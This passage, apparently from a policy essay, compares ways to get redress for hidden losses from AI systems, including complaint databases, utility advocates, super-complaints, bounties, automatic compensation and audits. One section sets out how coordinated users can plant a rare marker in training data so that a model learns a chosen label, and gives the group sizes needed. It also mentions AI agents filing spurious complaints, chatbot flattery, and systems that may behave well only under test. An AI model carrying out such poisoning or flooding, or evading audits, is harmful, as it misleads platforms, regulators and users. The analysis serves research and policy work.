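| CFPB complaint database | Complaints about financial companies | Replies to individuals, and some refunds and policy changes for whole groups |
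| RegretsReporter | YouTube videos they wish they hadn't watched | YouTube responded publicly but disclosed no change to its algorithm |
| FairFare | Records of ride-hailing drivers' pay | Drivers used the figures to organise and to influence legislation |

RegretsReporter was a browser extension from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Its study in 2020 and 2021 found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people outside the English-speaking world fared worst. Dai and colleagues point out that many YouTube users and ride-hailing drivers already suspected what the two projects found. The statistics made it harder for companies to dismiss these people's experiences as one-off problems.

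The CFPB's record is in dispute. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from insights in the complaint database. They blame the bureau's focus on resolving complaints one at a time.

The bureau's own account is quite different. CFPB (2017) credits student-loan complaints with prompting enforcement and policy changes worth more than $750 million to borrowers. In 2012 members of the armed forces complained that loan companies were blocking an interest-rate cut they were legally entitled to. The bureau passed the complaints to other agencies, whose enforcement action in 2014 returned $60 million to 77,000 people, or about $780 each. Other borrowers complained that lenders were demanding full repayment when a co-signer, often a parent, died or went bankrupt. After the bureau published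 a report on these complaints and its examiners intervened, at least six of the largest private lenders dropped the clause that allowed this.

So the statement by Dai and colleagues is too strong, unless they meant only statistical analysis of the public database. Officials who read many complaints and notice the same problem are also aggregating them, even if by hand. The CFPB lists complaints among the factors it uses to decide which companies to examine, and its *Four million complaints* says complaints help show where enforcement may be needed.

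The $750 million is still a generous estimate of what the complaints achieved. The bureau was assessing its own work, and the total includes debt relief for people harmed by for-profit colleges. Some of that money might have been returned without the complaints. The military case is stronger evidence because the bureau traces it from the first complaints to the refunds.

### Missing and fake reports

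A reporting system can collect reports only of harms that people notice. In the phone-bill case, 5% of those paying knew about the charge. If the same share of the 10 million users noticed the $30 overcharge, and 0.3% of those reported it (the rate at which HealthCare.gov patients appeal), the administrator would get 1,500 reports. That would be plenty for the test in the rural example. But users who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may not report it.

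Letting relatives report would help a little. Someone might report that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks, an example from Dai and colleagues. Public posts can also reveal slow changes that nobody reports as harm. Some of the same researchers separately studied Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They concluded that someone watching the forum could have seen this growth almost as it happened. The posts could not show whether GPT-4o caused it or how many users were affected.

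FairFare addresses the problem more directly, because drivers can contribute pay records even if they don't suspect that anything is wrong. Shoppers could pool their receipts in the same way, and software could then look for people who paid different prices for the same item at the same time. Volunteers would have to share their shopping history with the organisers, but they would not need to know that they had lost money.

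Studies of existing systems have also found that different groups report different problems at different rates. On social media, a problem spreads if it makes a funny or shocking post. Such posts helped users get the GPT-4o update of April 2025 withdrawn, but a billing error that affects a few thousand people is unlikely to go viral.

Fake complaints are a growing problem. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, 88% of them about credit reports, up from about 350,000 complaints in 2019. The bureau says AI agents help bad actors submit large numbers of duplicate and spurious complaints, which makes genuine ones harder to deal with. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud.

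That number warrants caution because companies have an interest in calling complaints fraudulent. One credit-reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of these returns. It may attract far more fakes than its competitors, or it may be quicker to reject complaints. The CFPB plans stronger identity checks and now tells people to take errors to the credit-reporting agency before complaining to the bureau. Both changes should reduce abuse, but they also make it harder for people with genuine complaints to contest errors.

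In the rural example, a deployer could hide discrimination by filing one fake urban report for every three genuine reports. The rural share would fall from 40% to 30%, too low to set off the alarm. A competitor could instead set off a false alarm. If the app treated everyone alike and 400 genuine reports had come in, about 125 fake rural ones would be enough. Asking for a receipt with each report would stop the crudest attempts, though software can forge receipts too.

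Deployers don't have to act even on sound evidence, as Mozilla found with YouTube. Outside administrators also tend to run out of money. Dai and colleagues note that many depend on charitable foundations, and that UberCheats, a once-praised browser extension, no longer exists.

### Changing what a model learns

Users can sometimes influence an AI system without the deployer's cooperation. Many systems learn from their users' data, so a group that coordinates changes to its data can change what the model learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large the group has to be.

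Suppose a freelancing platform uses a model to tag résumés with skills. Some freelancers agree to add an unusual punctuation mark to their résumés and label themselves as web developers. The platform trains its model on everyone's résumés, and the model learns to associate the mark with web development. A freelancer who uses the mark will then probably get that tag, whatever else is in the résumé.

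*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simple form of the result:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

α is the share of people who take part, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, in this case the punctuation mark. S(α) is the chance that the model gives the desired answer when someone adds the signal to their data. The formula assumes that the model always predicts the most likely answer for the data it saw, and that members can change both their text and its label.

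Success depends on whether the group's examples outnumber the ordinary ones with the same mark. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark and 0.1% of users take part, members' marked résumés outnumber ordinary marked ones by about ten to one, and the plan works at least 90% of the time. On a platform with 10 million users, 0.1% is 10,000 people.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times. When the group changed both text and labels, it could steer the model with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably make that label the model's top choice. Less training also made the model harder to steer. Hardt and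 colleagues revised the paper in 2024 to correct the part of the theory that deals with imperfect models.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more everyday use of the same idea, in which music listeners rearrange their playlists so that a streaming service recommends a particular song more often. This takes little technical skill and barely affects recommendations for other people. However, a single playlist has almost no effect, and the work leaves it to others to build an app that would organise participants.

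A later result in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that large platforms may be more vulnerable to coordinated users, because the same share of users means more people, who can learn more from their pooled data about which strategy will work. But *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that mistakes in carrying out a plan, especially in the labels, weaken it, so a small disciplined group may do better than a large careless one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers campaigns with different aims on one platform, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows that such campaigns can reduce each other's guaranteed success.

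The method is poorly suited to the $30 overcharge. It works by giving a new meaning to a rare signal, but shoppers who want lower prices for everybody need to change how the model treats ordinary baskets. The signal is then present in almost all the data. If ξ is 1, the formula gives no guarantee of success until more than half of all users join.

Recruiting even a small group also brings back free riding. Hardt and colleagues use Olson's reasoning to show why. Let S be the benefit a member gets, c the cost of joining, and γ the fraction of the benefit that people receive without joining. Joining is worthwhile if S − c is greater than γS, or

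S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose full success is worth $30 a year to each member and joining takes $5 worth of effort. If people who don't join still get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when members can expect to gain more than $10. The first recruits can't expect that, because a tiny group achieves almost nothing. Once the group is large enough for each member to gain more than $10, everyone has a reason to join and the group can sustain itself. A sponsor could pay people to join until then. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, members would have to gain more than $50, and even full success is worth only $30, so joining is never worth the effort.

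Only people who use the punctuation mark benefit from it, but anyone who hears about it can add it after the model has learned its meaning, without having helped to teach it. The group has to tell thousands of recruits about the mark while keeping it secret from everyone else, including the platform, which could delete it from every résumé.

### Bargaining over data

People could refuse to supply their data without a deal, instead of altering it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. These organisations could bargain over payment, how the companies may use the data, and what the companies must disclose.

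They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Companies with the computing power to exploit it then capture most of its value, and the people who produce it have less reason to continue. Vincent and colleagues describe how companies acquire valuable data through billions of seemingly low-stakes exchanges, in which a person gives up some data for a service. Someone who thinks the terms are unfair has as little reason to fight them alone as to fight a $30 overcharge.

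One legal obstacle is that competitors who agree on a common price may break antitrust law, even if each is tiny compared with the buyer. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create safe harbours, rules that protect such groups from prosecution. The researchers prefer bargaining to direct regulation partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but the companies could also use that influence to oppose the safe harbours.

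Bargaining power also depends on whether the buyer can do without the seller. A newspaper with a unique archive has leverage, but it has little to sell if an AI company can scrape the same material from another website, which is why Vincent and colleagues also want producers to block such workarounds. If 1% of a chatbot's users withdrew their conversations, the company could train on the other 99% and would probably notice little difference. The users who stayed could also free-ride on any better terms the boycott won.

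## Standing advocates, public enforcers and automatic redress

Pooled reports, class actions and data boycotts all need at least some of the affected people to act. Other institutions pay somebody to look for losses on the public's behalf, or make the company pay before anyone asks. If these institutions worked perfectly, the 10 million users in the $30 example would get their money back without ever noticing the loss.

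### Utility advocates

Most American households cannot choose who delivers their electricity, so state regulators called public utility commissions decide what the company may charge. A company that wants higher rates sends lawyers and economists to argue its case. A household that wanted to object would have to follow months of hearings to save a few dollars.

Since the 1970s, most states have funded a consumer advocate to represent utility customers. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026) counts advocates in 44 states and Washington, D.C. The money usually comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, so customers cannot free-ride. The median office has eight staff and an annual budget of $2 million, or $1 per household in a state with 2 million households.

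State advocates can see everything the company files, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission has to base its decision on the evidence, so it cannot ignore them. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, describe an Illinois case in which the electricity company ComEd asked in 2006 for an 11% return on its shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit that the state legislature created, hired an expert who argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

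Fremeth and colleagues also analysed 1,349 rate cases from 1980 to 2007. Commissions allowed utilities a return about 0.45 percentage points lower when the state had an advocate. This cost the average utility $7.9 million a year and took about $6.12 off a household's annual bill. Rate cases were also less common in these states, probably because utilities put off asking for increases when they expected opposition.

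The difference might reflect local politics, because states do not create advocates at random. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between states. They also tried predicting which states had an advocate from whether the state had an ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government but takes no part in utility cases. This gave a larger effect, 0.83 points. But states with an ombudsman may also be friendlier to consumers in other ways, so 0.45 is the safer estimate.

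A toolkit from the energy research group RMI cites a larger saving from the same study, $42 a year. Most of that would shift to households from business customers rather than from utilities. Fremeth and colleagues urge caution about the estimate, because only three states created an advocate during the years it covers.

Advocates report larger totals. The Citizens Utility Board (2025) says it has saved Illinois consumers more than $20 billion since 1984. At $6.12 a year each, the state's roughly 5 million households would have saved about $1.2 billion over 40 years. The $6.12 leaves out refunds and cases about other utilities, so actual savings should be higher than $1.2 billion. But utilities usually ask for more than they get, and the board may be counting as savings some rate increases that the commission would have refused anyway.

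A utility has to ask permission to raise its prices, but the deployer in the $30 example does not. The deployer also doesn't have to file an account of its costs or attend a hearing where an advocate could speak. A state that wanted advocates for AI users would therefore have to create a forum for them as well as pay their salaries.

Politicians can also weaken an advocate. Governors appoint many advocates, and a governor who is close to the utilities can choose someone unlikely to challenge them. Duncan and colleagues report that advocates have roughly a tenth of the staff and budget of the commissions they appear before, so they can't take every case. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its office, but according to RMI, state senators in Georgia say their state lost its office in the 2008 budget cuts. A bill to restore it did not pass.

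A nonprofit board is harder for a governor to control, but it may depend on donations. WGLT's *Here's how the Citizens Utility Board has saved Illinois consumers billions* (2024) notes that not everyone in the state knows what the board does. People are unlikely to defend the budget of an advocate they don't know about.

### Super-complaints

In Britain, some consumer groups can force a regulator to answer them. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a group designated by the government can file a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers. The competition authority then has 90 days to publish what it will do and why. Several other regulators accept super-complaints too.

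The groups pay for the research themselves. Which? funds its research largely from subscriptions to its product reviews, which are a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice, relies heavily on public money.

In 2018 Citizens Advice filed a super-complaint about the "loyalty penalty", the higher price companies charge customers who stay with them. It estimated that customers in five markets, including broadband and home insurance, were losing £4.1 billion a year. An AI pricing system could cause a similar kind of loss, since some insurers were already using models to predict which customers would renew without shopping around. Someone who renewed a policy saw only their own price and had no reason to think a new customer would pay less.

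Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. It forecast that the rule would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years. The FCA was already looking into insurance prices, so it might have acted without the super-complaint.

Regulators have to respond to a super-complaint, but they can decide to take no action. The insurance rule took more than three years to arrive. A group also has to find the problem before it can complain, and it has no special right to see a company's data.

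### Attorneys general and city agencies

American public enforcers can demand that data. Each state has an attorney general who can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and many can ask for a penalty for every violation. Taxpayers fund the work, though penalties can bring in far more than a case costs.

California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a million of the overcharged users lived there and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, more than eight times what the deployer took from all 10 million users in a year. Judges rarely impose that much, but penalties have to exceed the gain because enforcers miss so many violations. If they catch one overcharge in 20, the penalty has to average $600 per user to cancel out a gain of $30.

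These penalties can bring in large sums in Texas. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its biometric data law, which allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, more than twice the $650 million class settlement over the same feature. The Texas money went to the state, whereas the class settlement paid users who filed claims.

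New York City has its own enforcer, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency's powers to subpoena records and to sue for refunds, penalties and orders to stop a practice. The mayor has increased the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new research division for data-heavy investigations. It has also proposed a rule on AI chatbots. WilmerHale is a law firm that defends companies, so it has some reason to make the agency sound formidable. It is too early to say what the extra money has achieved.

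The department can act quickly against deception. If a price is outrageous but not deceptive, the department must first complete a long process to write a rule about the practice. A bill introduced in November 2026 would remove this step when a company exploits what customers don't know or charges them far more than what they get is worth.

Even a well-funded enforcer has to choose its cases. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they may choose the ones voters will notice. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports a law firm's finding that one of their clearest priorities is AI products that pose as substitutes for doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. The firm calls Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, a landmark.

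It is sensible to bring cases against chatbots that claim to be doctors, because bad medical advice can do serious harm and a screenshot of the claim is good evidence. When an agency lacks the staff to investigate every company, publicising a case can also warn the others. But publicity does little to deter a company that expects nobody to notice its overcharging. An agency could counter this by spending part of its budget on random checks, which would give it some chance of finding practices that nobody has noticed.

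### Bounties

Another way to find hidden losses is to pay people who already know about them. Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can file a "qui tam" suit on the government's behalf. Someone who wins usually gets between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. That money comes from the company, so taxpayers pay for little beyond the time of the government lawyers who review the cases.

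In the 2024 fiscal year, people filed 979 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act. Such suits brought in about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the Act that year. The government would have recovered some of that money without offering a bounty, but many of the people who file are employees who saw frauds no outsider could have seen.

If the same rule applied to the $30 overcharge, an engineer who had worked on the pricing model could earn $45 million by reporting it, assuming a 15% share of $300 million. The engineer would not need to have lost anything. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that people who bring qui tam suits can rely on the government's injury instead of their own.

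But the Act covers only money taken from the government, so legislators would have to create a new bounty for consumers. California has offered workers a similar bounty since 2004. They can sue for penalties the state could have claimed for breaches of labour law, and they now keep 35% of the money. The state's highest court held in 2023 that an Uber Eats driver whose own claim had to go to arbitration could still sue over violations against other workers. A consumer version might get round arbitration clauses in the same way, though companies would certainly contest it.

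Bounties also attract people looking for easy money. US patent law once allowed a fine of up to $500 for falsely marking a product as patented, with half going to whoever sued. In 2009 a court ruled that the fine applied to each item, and hundreds of suits followed, many about expired patent numbers on packaging. One suit concerned more than 21 billion cup lids, so the fine could in theory have exceeded $10 trillion. The cup maker won, and Congress abolished the bounty in 2011.

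A law against hidden overcharges could limit such suits by requiring proof that customers lost money, or by letting the attorney general dismiss trivial ones. Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Congress could not give private individuals this much of the government's power, although other courts had rejected that argument.

### Automatic compensation

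British broadband companies pay customers for some failures without waiting for a claim. The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, agreed a voluntary scheme with the industry that began in April 2019. ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026) gives the current rates:

| Failure | Payment |
|---|---|
| Loss of service not fixed within two working days | £10.34 a day |
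| An engineer misses an appointment | £32.31 |
| A new service starts late | £6.46 a day |

Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020) compares compensation for service failures before and after a scheme made payments automatic. Before the scheme, customers of all providers received an estimated £8 million every six months. In the second half of 2019, five providers alone paid more than £20.7 million. The scheme also set minimum payments, so the comparison does not show how many more people were paid.

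By 2024 the total was £63 million a year, in about a million payments. That is less than half the £142 million forecast quoted in the Communications Consumer Panel's *Broadband and landline auto-compensation from Monday 1 April*. Better service may explain part of the gap, since missed appointments and late starts each fell by 13.2% between 2023 and 2024. Providers could also be overlooking customers who qualify.

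Under the scheme, customers don't have to trace who caused a loss. Their own provider pays even if the network operator or a contractor caused the failure, and the companies settle the bill among themselves. A similar rule for AI would make a shop refund an overcharged customer even if the fault lay in software it had rented. The shop would then have a good reason to choose its supplier carefully.

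Ofcom chose these three failures partly because they "could be clearly defined and measured". Customers still have to report a loss of service. When Ofcom reviewed the first year, most providers were not yet treating a fault that came back within 48 hours as the same fault, so a bad repair could restart the count of how long a customer had been without service. The scheme is also voluntary, and Ofcom (2025) found that 9% of broadband customers were with providers outside it. ISPreview adds that the payments push up bills and that smaller providers find the system expensive to set up.

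Automatic redress requires defining a failure in advance, which seriously limits its use for harms from AI. Rules could require an automatic credit whenever a shop charges more than its posted price, or whenever a support chatbot keeps someone waiting for more than ten minutes. But a company might respond to the second rule by having the chatbot end conversations after nine minutes. There is also no obvious measurement that would trigger a payment when an AI system flatters a user or steers a reader towards a sponsored book.

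### Redress schemes run by a regulator

A regulator can instead work out the loss afterwards and order companies to pay. Britain is attempting this for car loans. Dealers who arranged loans took commissions from lenders, and many customers did not know about these commissions. Under some agreements, a dealer earned more by setting a higher interest rate.

Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts* describes the FCA's scheme, which covers 12.1 million loans made between 2007 and 2024. The average payment would be about £830. The FCA expects 75% of eligible people to claim. The average in the FTC's study of American class actions was 4%, though people also have much more reason to claim £830 than $30. Lenders would pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs. The FCA estimates that handling the complaints through the courts and the financial ombudsman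 instead would cost lenders over £6 billion more.

The scheme is only partly automatic. Consumers who have already complained wait for an answer, but lenders invite everyone else to opt in, and the FCA gives those consumers six months to do so. Some of the inertia that keeps people from filing class action claims will therefore remain.

Nobody has received compensation under the scheme yet. Three lenders and a group representing borrowers challenged it, and a tribunal suspended the calculation and payment of compensation, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*. Wraight (2026), in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, reports that the hearing will begin on 16 February 2027. If the challengers win and the FCA revises the scheme, payments may not begin until 2028 or later.

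The FCA has also found mistakes in its own figures. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) explains that the data behind part of the formula put some loans in the wrong category. A car loan has a written contract that states the interest rate. It would be harder to work out what millions of people would have paid without a pricing model that changed every week, unless the company had kept the right records.

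### What these bodies would need to see

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public can challenge a company's decisions about AI only if people can organise, power is divided among bodies that check one another, and information comes from sources other than the company. They draw these conditions from theories of democracy and support them with examples, but do not measure how much each one matters. The conditions still help explain why the same institution might work for electricity and fail for AI.

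Most existing rights to challenge an AI system belong to individuals. Cohen and Suzor want groups to have formal ways to demand a review and to help write the rules. Super-complaints are one such way, but only groups that the government has designated can use them. Cohen and Suzor accept that a forum may need criteria to keep out people acting in bad faith, but they oppose invitation-only participation.

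Cohen and Suzor also warn against relying on one powerful guardian. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he soon returned after staff and investors objected. Google closed an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. They prefer several partly independent bodies whose staff a company cannot dismiss for raising a problem. If an attorney general ignored the $30 overcharge, a consumer advocate or a whistleblower could still pursue it. Running several bodies costs more, and companies may have to answer the same questions several times.

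Independent information is the hardest condition to meet with AI. An enforcer investigating the overcharge would need logs of every price the system showed, the price it would have shown without the adjustment, and the data it used. The deployer would have to start keeping these logs before anyone suspected an overcharge. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI will require organisations that use such systems to keep logs for at least six months, but most shop pricing is not on the high-risk list.

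The company supplies the logs, so somebody also has to test the live system. The Instacart study took 437 volunteers. Many companies' terms forbid fake accounts, but a regulator with the right to create them could repeat the study every week. A deployer might learn to recognise the tests and behave well during them, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Test accounts could also miss a chatbot that harms only a small minority of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained. Comparing the test results with logs from real users would help with both problems.

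Outside auditors need legal protection as well. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. A law could stop companies from suing or banning people who test their systems in good faith, provided the testers protect any personal data they find. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but only for studying certain broad risks.

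Auditors whom a company hires may be too lenient because they want the company to hire them again. Cohen and Suzor suggest borrowing rules from financial auditing. Companies would have to change auditors regularly, buy no other services from them, and publish the results. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right, since a rival could learn a lot from a pricing model. Companies should therefore show the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the findings.

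Governments could sometimes use existing offices instead of creating new agencies. *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes giving existing officials, such as Canada's privacy commissioner, a stronger mandate to audit the AI that public bodies use. These officials would still need staff who could read the systems' logs.

### The designs compared

| Design | Noticing the loss | Tracing it | Making a demand | Finding a forum |
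|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-style advocate | Reads company filings, which AI deployers do not have to make | Filings show who sets the price | Paid staff, whom politicians can defund | Strong for utilities, missing for AI |
| Super-complaint | Depends on a consumer group's own research | The group or the regulator investigates | Designated groups only | The regulator must answer but need not act |
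| Attorney general or city agency | Can demand records, but needs a reason to look | Strong, using subpoenas | Public lawyers, who may prefer visible cases | Courts, with penalties per violation |
| Bounty | Strong if an insider comes forward | The insider often knows who is responsible | A large reward, which also attracts weak suits | Courts, if a law creates the bounty |
| Automatic compensation | Company records, plus some customer reports | The customer's own provider pays | Not needed for failures defined in advance | Rules agreed beforehand, if the company has joined |
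| Regulator-run redress | The regulator investigates | Company records identify who owes what | People who have not complained may have to opt in | The regulator orders payment, but legal challenges can delay it |
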